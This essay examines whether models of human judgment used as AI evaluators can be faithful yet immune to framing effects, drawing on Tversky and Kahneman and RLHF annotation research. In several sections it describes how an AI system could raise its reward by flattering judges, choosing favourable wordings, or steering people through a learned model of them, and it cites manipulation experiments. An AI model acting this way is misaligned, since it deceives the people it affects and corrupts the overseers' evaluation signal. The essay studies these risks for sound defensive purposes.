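# Can a model of human judgment be faithful yet immune to framing effects?

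## Models of human judges and the framing effects they must reproduce or remove

An evaluator model predicts how a person or group would judge an output or outcome, and its prediction serves as the score. The best-known kind is the reward model, which developers fit to human comparisons or ratings and use to train another AI system or select among its outputs. A newer kind is the digital twin, a language model that uses one person's earlier answers to predict their further answers. Both stand in for human judges, who often answer differently when the same facts are worded differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect. An accurate model of these judges will reproduce their framing effects, so a model without those effects no longer predicts how the judges would answer.

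### Why anyone would replace the judge with a model

One reason to model human judges is that training an AI system can take far more verdicts than any panel of people could give. The more interesting reason is that the system can influence the people who judge it. Suppose an AI system drafts a plan for running a hospital and a person scores the plan. If training rewards high scores, the system can raise its score by drafting better plans, but also by flattering the person, leaving out awkward facts, or insisting that patients will suffer unless the plan goes through today. This can happen without any intent on the system's part, because if flattered judges give higher scores, training on those scores will favour outputs that flatter.

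If the score comes from a model fitted to answers from people who never met the system, the system cannot change those answers because they are already recorded. It has no live person to wear down, and it cannot try one compliment after another until something works.

This protection is limited because the model still has to read something. If it reads the system's own sales pitch, an accurate model of people who respond to flattery will predict the verdict they would give when flattered, and the designer has gained rather little. A careful designer would therefore give the model only a description of the outcome, covering what the plan does, for how many patients, and at what price. But the same outcome can be worded in different ways, such as a treatment keeping 90% of patients alive or losing 10% of them. If the people being modeled respond to that choice of words, a good model of them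 will too. Whoever writes the description can then change the score without making a false statement, so an AI system that writes it regains its influence.

### Frames, anchors and presentation

A frame is a way of presenting something that leaves the facts under judgment unchanged, and a framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a change of frame alone. For example, a shop that charges more for card payments than for cash can call the difference a card surcharge or a cash discount. Consumers give up a discount more readily than they pay a surcharge, so representatives of the credit-card industry asked for the label "cash discount". The example comes from the economist Richard Thaler and appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the 1981 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman that made the subject famous.

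Tversky and Kahneman's term "decision frame" is a bit wider than this. It covers the decision-maker's whole conception of the acts, outcomes and probabilities, which depends partly on the wording and partly on their norms, habits and personal characteristics. Two people can therefore read the same sentence and adopt different frames.

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen number or answer on a later estimate. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, recount the standard example, an experiment from 1974. People estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations, after first saying whether it was above or below a given percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those given 10% and 45% among those given 65%.

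A presentation effect is a change in judgment that comes from order, layout, response scale or similar features of how a question is presented. For example, some respondents reported their daily television viewing on a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", while others used a scale whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. The usual explanation is that respondents take the options as a hint about how much television is normal.

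### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman's main example is a choice between two public health programmes. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people.

A first group of 152 chose between these:

- Programme A: "200 people will be saved."
- Programme B: a one-third probability that all 600 live, and a two-thirds probability that nobody does, again in terms of people "saved".

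Of this group, 72% took the certain 200 and 28% took the gamble. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programmes in terms of deaths:

- Programme C: "400 people will die."
- Programme D: a one-third probability that nobody will die, and a two-thirds probability that 600 people will.

Here 22% chose the certain option, C, and 78% chose the gamble, D. But C is the same as A, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, and D is the same as B. Support for the risky programme rose by 50 percentage points because the outcomes were described as lives lost instead of lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

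Their explanation, prospect theory, holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit counts for less than the one before. A square root roughly approximates this value curve, though it ignores that the theory's actual curve is steeper for losses and that the theory weights probabilities unevenly. In the first wording, the reference point is 600 deaths, so survivors are gains. The sure programme is worth √200, about 14.1, and the gamble ⅓ × √600, about 8.2, so people prefer the sure programme. In the second wording, the reference point is no deaths, so deaths are losses. The sure programme is now a loss of √400, or 20, and the gamble a loss of ⅔ × √600, about 16.3, so people prefer the gamble. If the value curves were straight lines, the order of preference would be the same in both wordings. On this account, respondents understand both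 descriptions but value them from different reference points, and a model that fits their choices well has to learn those reference points too.

### How large the effect is

The effect is smaller than the original 50 points. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people, as part of a test of 13 psychological effects. They measured effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. For the disease problem, d was 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67, compared with 1.13 in the original data. A d of 0.60 corresponds roughly to support for the gamble rising from 36% to 64%. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and its size varied between samples no more than measurement error would produce. It was about the same in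 the laboratory and online, and inside and outside the United States.

The same project tested anchoring and several wording and presentation effects, which gives a sense of proportion:

| What changes between the two groups | d in the original study | d in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes as lives saved or lives lost (disease problem) | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| "Should the country allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy | 0.65 | 1.96 |
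| A high or a low number before an estimate (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Low or high response scale for television viewing | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Order of two questions about admitting foreign reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The original anchoring figure is an average over 15 questions from a different design, so the figures in that row are only loosely comparable. The famous example is far from the largest effect in the table. Swapping "allow" for "forbid" changed people's answers about three times as much, measured in d, and an evaluator model might have to answer questions about what somebody should permit.

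Later work on the disease problem agrees fairly well with the lower figure. In *Online panels in social science research*, support for the gamble rose from 26.3% to 59.0% among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and from 36.3% to 62.9% among attentive respondents from a second recruitment service. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but this did not change the size of the effect. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* varied the subject matter, the numbers and the layout across many tiny experiments, and the effect averaged about 26 points. For standard versions of the problem, 25 to 35 points is a better working figure than 50.

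It is less clear whether the effect is constant across people and circumstances. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) put the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020. They describe the 2014 estimate as very close to what meta-analyses find, but their own effect was larger, grew with people's stress and worry about the virus, and differed substantially between nations. Their volunteers came through social media and nearly three quarters were women, so the comparison with earlier samples is imperfect. If the link with stress and worry holds, a model fitted to calm respondents would underestimate how much the wording influences frightened ones.

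Framing also shifts moral judgments. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described a moral case in positive or negative terms. They found an effect of d = 0.50 when different people saw the different descriptions. They also found signs of publication bias, so 0.50 is probably too high.

### Whether the two wordings state the same facts

A serious objection to reading any of this as a pure framing effect is that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. A reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live, and could take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. In that case the two groups had different information and could reasonably give different answers.

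The objection is partly right. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) report that researchers can amplify, eliminate or reverse the usual pattern by choosing which outcomes each option mentions. Earlier studies had suggested that the effect arises only when the descriptions are mismatched across the two frames. DeKay and Dou found some effect even when every option gave the numbers of both survivors and deaths, but only 97 of their participants saw that version. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people and still found the effect among the 477 who chose between complete descriptions. DeKay concludes that mismatched descriptions account for only part of the framing effect. Requiring complete descriptions for an evaluator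 model therefore removes one source of the effect, but some of it will remain.

### Populations and individuals

In the disease problem, each person sees only one wording, so the figures of 28% and 78% show how a population's choices shift but not which individuals would switch, or even how many.

If the two groups were alike, the results are compatible with anywhere from 6% to 50% of people giving the same answer under both wordings. Suppose r is the share who would take the gamble only when the wording mentions lives saved. Because these people go against the trend, the share who switch in the usual direction must be 50% plus r. That leaves 50% minus 2r who would give the same answer both times, and r can be anywhere from 0 to 22%.

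Tversky and Kahneman ran one test in which the same people answered both versions, though on a different problem. One version was a two-stage game with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where the player would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Players had to choose before the game began. The other version offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45 outright, so the overall odds and prizes were the same. Of the 205 people who answered both, 101 gave matching answers, 83 switched in the direction the theory predicts, and 21 switched the other way. The share choosing the $30 option therefore differed by 30 percentage points between versions, while about half of the people changed their answer. Some of that switching is presumably the inconsistency people also show when they answer an identical question twice.

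Data for building digital twins have the same gap. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three waves of surveys, then repeated the experiments on judgment and choice in a fourth wave to measure how consistently people answered. Average agreement was about 82%. The repeated questions included the disease problem, but each person saw the same wording both times, so the data show how consistently a person answers within one frame but not whether that person would have answered differently in the other.

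Toubia and colleagues tested whether each twin matched its own person's answers and whether the twins together reproduced the average experimental effects found in the human sample, including the framing effect. A population of twins that ignored the wording of the disease problem would have failed the second test.

### Faithful and frame-invariant

An evaluator model is faithful if it gives the judgment that the modelled person would give in each frame. It is frame-invariant, or immune to framing, if it gives the same judgment in every frame of the same facts. A faithful model of the 1981 students puts support for the gamble at 28% in one wording and 78% in the other. A frame-invariant model has to return one number for both wordings, so it will be wrong about at least one. Whether it returns 28%, 78% or the midpoint of 53%, its answer amounts to a claim about what the students really thought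 of the gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman did not settle which claim is right. They compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. If the relative height of two peaks seems to change as a traveller moves, some of the impressions must be wrong. They note, however, that preferences have no standard like a mountain's true height, which can be measured. They also think people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but are often unsure how to resolve the inconsistencies they notice. For the disease problem, they find it "not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

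An evaluator model has to produce a score. Its designer can keep the framing effect, which lets whoever words the descriptions influence the score, or apply a correction, meaning any rule that replaces the predicted judgment with another to remove the effect. Someone must then choose a basis for preferring the corrected score to the one the person would have given. The question is whether any such basis leaves the result a model of that person's judgment.

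## Why exact fidelity and frame invariance exclude each other

Let J(x,f) be the probability that a person approves of the facts x when reading them in frame f, and let M(x,f) be an evaluator model's prediction of J(x,f). In the disease problem, x is the choice between the two programmes, f is the wording in lives saved (the gain frame) or lives lost (the loss frame), and J is the probability of choosing the gamble. The examples below treat the 1981 students as a single judge, with J = 28% in the gain frame and J = 78% in the loss frame. These are group figures, so they only illustrate what J might be for one person.

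Fidelity requires M(x,f) = J(x,f) in every frame. Invariance requires M(x,f) = M(x,f′) for any two frames f and f′ of the same facts. If a model meets both conditions, then

J(x,f) = M(x,f) = M(x,f′) = J(x,f′)

so the person's own judgment is the same in both frames. Conversely, if J is the same in every frame, a faithful model is automatically invariant. The two conditions are therefore compatible only where the person shows no framing effect. Nothing in this argument depends on how the model works, so a larger network or more training data would not get around it.

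Allowing small errors helps only if the framing effect is small too. Suppose the model may miss J by up to e in each frame, and its predictions for the two frames may differ by up to d. Then the gap in the person's judgments can be at most 2e + d. With the original gap of 50 points, a model accurate to within 10 points must still change its prediction by at least 30 points between frames. With a gap of 28 points, roughly what the large replication found, that minimum change falls to 8 points. For weak framing effects, a designer could reasonably decide that a model is accurate enough and consistent enough across frames.

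Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reached the same conclusion about theories of choice. They regard invariance as essential to rational choice, but people violate it, so no theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should. A researcher can keep two theories, one for each purpose, but the designer of an evaluator model needs a single score and wants it both to predict the person's judgments and to be a sound basis for training.

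Invariance is only meaningful once somebody has decided which descriptions are equivalent. Treating the two wordings as stating different facts seems to remove the conflict, since invariance would then not require the same score for both. But if every change of wording counts as a change of facts, every model is trivially invariant, and whoever writes the descriptions can influence the score as much as before.

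### The accuracy an invariant model gives up

An invariant model has to give one number, m, for all frames of the same facts. Suppose frame f accounts for a share p(f) of the descriptions, and let a be the average of J over the frames, weighted by those shares. The model's average squared error is

Σ p(f) · (J(x,f) − m)² = Σ p(f) · (J(x,f) − a)² + (a − m)²

There is no cross term because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of J across frames, which does not depend on m. The second is zero when m = a. So an invariant model has the smallest error when it predicts the average, and that error equals the variance.

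With two frames, let p be the share of one of them and D the gap between the two values of J. The average lies (1 − p)D away from J in that frame and pD away from J in the other. The least possible error is therefore

p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D²

For the disease problem, D is 0.5 and the results depend heavily on how common each wording is:

| Share of descriptions in the loss frame | Best single prediction | Error in the gain frame | Error in the loss frame | Average squared error |
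|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 25 points | 25 points | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 38% | 10 points | 40 points | 0.0400 |
| 5% | 30.5% | 2.5 points | 47.5 points | 0.0119 |
| 1% | 28.5% | 0.5 points | 49.5 points | 0.0025 |

As the loss frame becomes rarer, the prediction for it gets worse, but the average error shrinks because so few descriptions use it.

An ordinary accuracy test would have trouble detecting this. Testers usually see only people's choices, not J, and even a model that predicts the probabilities perfectly will have errors on individual choices. When the loss frame makes up 5% of the data, a perfectly faithful model has an average squared error of about 0.200 on individual choices, and the best invariant model has 0.212. If the tester instead counts how often people chose the option each model rated more likely, the faithful model gets 72.3% right and the invariant model 69.5%.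 A tester could easily mistake this gap of about three points for an ordinary difference in model quality, even though the invariant model's predicted probability is off by almost 50 points whenever the loss frame appears.

Reward models have a related problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons between AI responses, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the pairs. With 10% of the pairs swapped, the share of comparisons the models ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The typical difference in score between the better and worse response shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped pairs in the smaller of two models and about 33% in the larger. Random swaps are not framing effects, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that standard accuracy can stay high despite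 serious faults in what a model has learned.

A more direct test is to give the model the same facts in both frames and compare the gap in its predictions with the gap in people's answers. This requires data from people who answered in both frames, or at least from comparable groups, one for each frame.

### When the judged system writes the description

The calculation so far assumes that the shares of the frames are fixed, but if the AI system under evaluation writes the description, it also chooses the frame. Suppose training rewards the system for approval of the risky programme. Switching from the gain frame to the loss frame raises approval by 50 points, from 28% to 78%, although the same people live and die. A faithful model reproduces the whole increase, because the person's approval would have risen too, while an invariant model shows no increase.

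The average error is therefore a poor guide to how much a system can gain. In the 5% case, the two models differed by 0.012 in average squared error, but a system can gain 50 points by exploiting one and nothing by exploiting the other. The gain depends on the difference between the system's current frame and the best frame available, however rarely that frame appeared in the data.

Reframing can also change which outcome scores highest. Suppose that in plain wording 60% of people approve of one hospital plan and 50% approve of another, but the best available wording raises the first plan to 65% and the second to 75%. A system that can choose the wording will score higher by proposing the second plan. If rewording added the same amount to every plan, the scores would be inflated but the ranking would stay the same. There is no obvious reason to expect that, and a system trained hard on such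 scores would tend to favour outcomes that gain a lot from flattering descriptions.

A compromise model might keep only a fraction k of the framing effect, predicting a + k(J − a). The system can then gain kD by switching frames, and the average squared error is (1 − k)²p(1 − p)D². With both frames equally common in the disease problem, the trade-off looks like this:

| Fraction of the framing effect kept | Gain from switching frames | Average squared error |
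|---|---|---|
| 100% (faithful) | 50 points | 0 |
| 90% | 45 points | 0.0006 |
| 50% | 25 points | 0.0156 |
| 0% (invariant) | 0 points | 0.0625 |

The first reductions in framing sensitivity lower accuracy by almost nothing, and the last ones lower it the most. A designer who cares about both can therefore get a good part of the protection with a fairly small loss of accuracy, but full immunity requires accepting the entire loss.

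Checking the model again after deployment could make matters worse. Suppose the system has learned to write every description in the loss frame, and the developer collects new human answers to those descriptions. The faithful model still predicts them perfectly. The invariant model, trained when the loss frame was rare, still predicts 30.5%, while 78% of people now approve, so its squared error is about 0.226. On this evidence the developer would probably prefer the faithful model or refit the invariant one. But refitting it to the new answers would raise its prediction to 78%, and the system would get its 50 points one round of training later. An invariant model that predicts the average over frames is protected only if the system can't control how often each frame appears.

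Using a language model as a stand-in, without fitting it to people's answers, could let the system gain even more from rewording its proposals. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares 17 language models with 30 human participants in choices between pairs of products. Ratings, prices and persuasive nudges often shifted the models' choices three to ten times as much as the people's. However, the models were making their own choices, not instructed to predict a particular person's, and ratings and prices are facts about a product rather than frames. Still, if a stand-in responded to wording more strongly than the person it represents, k would be greater than 1, and the system would gain more by rewording its proposal for the stand-in than for the person.

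### Steering people with a model of their choices

With two known wordings, a system can try both. Real descriptions can vary in many ways, so the system has to search for the most favourable one. A person would tire of the repeated questions or notice the search, but a system in training can query a model of that person millions of times.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, provided early evidence that steering learned on a model carries over to people. They fitted a neural network to people's recorded choices in simple games, trained a second system to steer that network, and then tested the second system on new people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might pay a small reward, and the system was set to steer them toward one of the squares, the target. Before each choice, the system decided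 which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. The new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards.

The network's resemblance to real people seems to have mattered. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering system against a standard learning algorithm instead of the network fitted to human choices. That system got the algorithm to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the fitted network to choose it only 58% of the time. An accurate model of people therefore helps in training a system to steer them, and a designer who aims for fidelity is trying to build such a model.

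These games did not involve framing, because the timing of the rewards changed what people experienced. Steering may also lead to situations that the training data did not cover, where the learned model predicts people poorly. In the squares game, the steering system reached 76% against the network and 70% against people, although differences between the groups of participants might explain some of that gap. With an evaluator model, a system could likewise find descriptions that score well with the model but would not persuade anyone. Its gain would then come partly from the person's real framing effect and partly from the model's mistakes, which only better prediction would reduce.

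Later work supports the basic finding. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether quantitative models or general psychological principles better influence choices. Teams designed reward schedules to draw people towards one of two options in a repeated task. More than 3,000 people took part, according to Technion UK (2025), and the two options were objectively equal in value. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that the approach based on quantitative models worked best.

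An experiment in Li and Yin's 2024 paper, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, comes closer to framing. Participants received an AI system's recommendation and an explanation of which features had influenced it. Their tasks included guessing someone's income and predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Li and Yin fitted a model to people's decisions, then used it to search for explanations that would push new participants towards a chosen answer. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered explanation had to support it. The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair between groups, for example between men and women in the income task, and participants generally noticed nothing wrong. Li and Yin also used the method to try to improve decisions, and it succeeded in most of the tasks.

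An altered explanation is not quite a frame, since it also misrepresents why the AI system made its recommendation. Li and Yin's model of the participants was crude. They fitted it to the answers of 42 to 80 people per task, and it predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. Exact fidelity therefore seems unnecessary for steering people, and a designer cannot count on an evaluator model's ordinary inaccuracy to prevent it.

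An AI system may not need a separate model of a person to manipulate them if it can talk to them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants shifted towards harmful options in 42.3% of emotional decisions after interacting with a manipulative AI agent, compared with 12.8% after interacting with a neutral one. The rate was similar, at 41.5%, for a second manipulative agent equipped with additional strategies. Using a model of human judgment as the evaluator prevents the system from manipulating the person through conversation, but if the model is faithful, wording can still influence its judgments.

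### Why dropping random error is different

Someone who favours an invariant model could reply that departing from a person's actual answers is sometimes an improvement. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) provides good evidence for this. It analysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients as more or less likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the ratings from the scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the equations, but 86% of the equations predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated.

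The improvement was small. The correlation with the true diagnosis averaged 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. But the improvement held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the equations to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, the models again outperformed the psychologists in 86% of the comparisons. Even when he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, the models did better in 72%.

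Goldberg explains this mainly by random error. Psychologists get bored, tired or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days, while an equation always gives the same answer. But a linear equation also discards any valid judgment that depends on how scores combine, such as treating one high score as alarming only when another is low. The model's advantage over the judge is therefore

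G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well a linear equation can predict the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a linear equation can predict the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. C is the correlation between what the equations leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the ratings, so it measures valid judgment that the linear model misses. With the average values over all patients, the first term is about 0.07 and the second about 0.05, so the model gained slightly more from dropping inconsistency than it lost by oversimplifying.

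Goldberg's models were unfaithful to individual answers, but this does not make them frame-invariant. Suppose a person answers the same question many times in each frame, with enough forgetting in between. Random variation averages out, so the average approaches J(x,f) in one frame and J(x,f′) in the other. Collecting more answers does not remove the gap between these averages. In the two-frame example, a model can drop all the random variation and still have a framing effect of 50 points.

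Goldberg quotes a similar point from a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser. If judges share a misconception about how much a piece of information matters, a model of them will also give it the wrong weight. Averaging across judges does not correct a shared error either. In Goldberg's data, the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of that average reached only 0.33, probably because averaging had already removed most of the random error. If all 29 had been susceptible to the same wording, the average would have been too.

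Wu draws the same distinction for human feedback. Aggregating more answers can deal with random noise, but framing and context produce structured errors that methods for random noise handle poorly. In Wu's experiments, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward models' signal, while swapping them in the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. If wording sways people most when they are nearly undecided, which seems plausible, framing would cause the most errors in the pairs where errors harm reward models most.

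A framing effect can look like random noise when nobody records the frame. Suppose people saw one of the two wordings at random, and the model's input contains only the numbers of people who live and die. The model will then learn the average judgment across the two frames and be invariant, although nobody chose this. Treating the effect as noise may be acceptable while the wording is random, but not once a system optimized for the score chooses the wording.

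Another difference is that Goldberg could test whether the correction was an improvement by comparing the psychologists and their models with actual diagnoses. The disease problem has no equivalent of a diagnosis to compare with 28%, 78% or anything in between.

### What else a model could be faithful to

The formal conflict disappears if the model's target does not depend on the frame. Suppose the target T(x) is a single number for each set of facts x. A model that predicts T(x) exactly is both accurate about its target and frame-invariant. The hard part is then choosing T(x) and explaining why it still counts as the person's judgment.

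Changing what a model learns to predict can matter a great deal, even when the data come from the same people. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show this with a mathematical model of police searches in which officers are biased against African Americans and search them on weaker suspicion. If an algorithm learns to predict whether an officer would search someone, it becomes more likely to recommend searching African Americans as the officers' bias increases. If it instead learns from completed searches to predict whether someone is carrying contraband, more bias among the officers makes it less likely to recommend searching African Americans.

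This reversal happens because officers notice suspicious behaviour that does not appear in the data. The people they search are therefore more likely to be carrying contraband than their recorded characteristics suggest, and the algorithm overestimates the risk for everyone else. The more biased officers are against African Americans, the less suspicion they need before searching them, so the less this selection inflates the group's estimated risk. Rambachan and Roth assume that the search results are accurate, so their result would not hold if, for example, officers planted evidence.

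When the human judgment is a forecast, a designer may be able to do the same and predict the outcome instead of the judge. An evaluator model for the hospital plan could predict how many patients will survive. But somebody still has to decide whether a certain 200 survivors are better than a one-third chance of 600, and later events will not settle that. For judgments of this kind, there are four main candidates for T(x):

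- The average of J over the frames. This gives 53% in the disease problem if both wordings have equal weight, and 30.5% if the loss frame has a weight of 5%. It needs no view about which wording is misleading, but someone has to choose the weights.
- J in one fixed frame. This gives 28% or 78%, depending on the frame. The prediction is easy to check, because people can actually answer in that frame, but choosing the frame amounts to choosing between two opposite majorities.
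- A latent judgment, which the person is supposed to hold beneath the distortion caused by the frame. If one wording distorts and the other does not, this could be 28% or 78%. If both distort, it could be some other number, even one outside that range. Nobody can observe it directly, so any estimate depends on assumptions about the distortion, and it may not exist.
- A reflective judgment, which the person gives after seeing both frames side by side and reconsidering. The original figures do not show what this would be. Researchers can ask people for it, but it is an answer to a new and different question, and the way they present the two frames could influence it.

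None of these targets makes the model faithful in the original sense. By the formula above, each target's squared error against people's actual answers is the variance of J across frames plus the squared distance between T(x) and the average. If both wordings are equally common in the disease problem, the average target has a squared error of 0.0625. Either fixed-frame target has an error of 0.125, because it is exactly right for half of the descriptions and wrong by 50 points for the other half. The average, weighted by how often each frame occurs in the data, is therefore always the most accurate target, and a designer who prefers another one needs a reason other than predictive accuracy.

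## Framing and presentation effects in the human feedback used to train AI

Tversky and Kahneman chose both wordings of the disease problem and knew which one each student had read. Developers who collect human feedback to train an AI system usually get only one answer to each question, in one frame, so their data can contain large framing effects that nobody can detect. The standard method for training on this feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare or rate a model's responses and their judgments are used to train a reward model.

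### From the annotation screen to the training label

Suppose an annotator compares two replies to someone whose elderly parents keep falling. Reply A lists local services, while reply B offers more reassurance. The verdict becomes a training label after several steps, and the developer's choices at each step can change that label.

Before annotators see either reply, developers select them and instruct them how to interpret "good" behaviour, as *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) points out. Annotators can still interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive and choose B. Annotators' beliefs about the purpose of the task can also affect their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025)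 cites studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgment because they thought their answers would shape a learning system.

The rater then sees the two replies in some order. Wu recounts a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A developer can randomise the positions so that neither of two AI systems benefits on average, but individual labels will still depend partly on which reply was on the right.

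The wording of the replies also affects annotators' preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several known biases, including giving too much weight to a reply's opening words and preferring longer replies or certain formatting. These are not always framing effects, since a longer reply may contain more information. But if two replies state the same facts and the annotator prefers one for its opening sentence, that is a framing effect caused by a sentence the AI system in training wrote.

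Next, the annotator records a preference on a scale. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early RLHF work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. The developers then reduced the answer to a binary label, marking one reply as chosen and the other as rejected.

This last step removes some framing effects and magnifies others. Suppose 1 on the eight-point scale is the strongest preference for A and 8 the strongest for B. A change of wording that moves an annotator from 4 to 1 leaves the label unchanged, while one that moves the annotator from 5 to 4 flips the label from B to A, the same label that an answer of 1 receives.

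How many labels a flattering phrase flips depends on how close the replies are in quality. Suppose annotators' leanings are spread evenly between −10 and 10, with positive numbers favouring reply A, and the phrase shifts every leaning one point towards A. Only the labels of annotators who started between −1 and 0 change, and they make up 5% of the total. If the replies are closer in quality and leanings range only from −2 to 2, the same phrase flips 25% of the labels.

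Some developers collect separate ratings instead of asking annotators to compare responses directly, then pair the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If an annotator's ratings drift from one screen to the next, the drift can determine which response counts as better.

Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and notes that the effects of subtle interface changes are not well studied. As of 2026, no open-model developer had released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods. The evidence on framing in human feedback therefore comes from a few public datasets and small experiments.

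### Having no opinion, constructing one and holding one

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should ask whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must click something.
- A constructed preference is one the person puts together on the spot, from whichever considerations the question brings to mind.
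- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or its execution, such as misreading a reply.
- A genuine preference is one the person already holds, though perhaps not firmly.

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. Other survey researchers found that the distribution of answers changes a lot when respondents can say "I don't know", an option annotators often lack.

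These distinctions affect what an evaluator model could be faithful to. If someone holds a settled preference, J(x,f) is the same in every frame, so a faithful model is also frame-invariant. If the person constructs a preference when asked, J varies with the frame because the wording brings different considerations to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an average can still be informative in this case. They would count someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A, and they think training on that preference can be defensible. If the person has no opinion, a model can still predict the average answer, but the developer learns nothing from it about the person's values.

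A single answer is not enough to tell which type it is, so they propose four tests. The developer can ask an annotator the same question again later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or check whether the annotator takes a consistent position across different questions about the same value. For the first three tests, an annotator's score is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer. Ratings on a 100-point scale count as the same if they are within about 15 points of each other.

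These tests cannot detect an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person's answers will be consistent. The rewording test also needs a baseline. If 20% of annotators change their answer when the wording changes, but 15% change it when they see the same wording twice, the wording accounts for a fairly small part of the inconsistency.

Basic testing, which repeats some annotations, is cheap. In a worked example, Ghafouri and colleagues repeat 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Testing with reworded questions takes more effort because someone has to write pairs of questions that differ only in wording.

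### Inconsistent ratings in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated AI responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts for an AI system.

For PRISM, they first looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts where one annotator's ratings of the responses differed by at least 15 points. Their main count is 136 of 683 pairs (20%), but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). Neither figure is a good measure of unstable judgment, because the responses could differ even when the prompts matched. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those had responses from the same model.

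Those 44 pairs are better evidence. In each, the annotator rated the same thing twice, and the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

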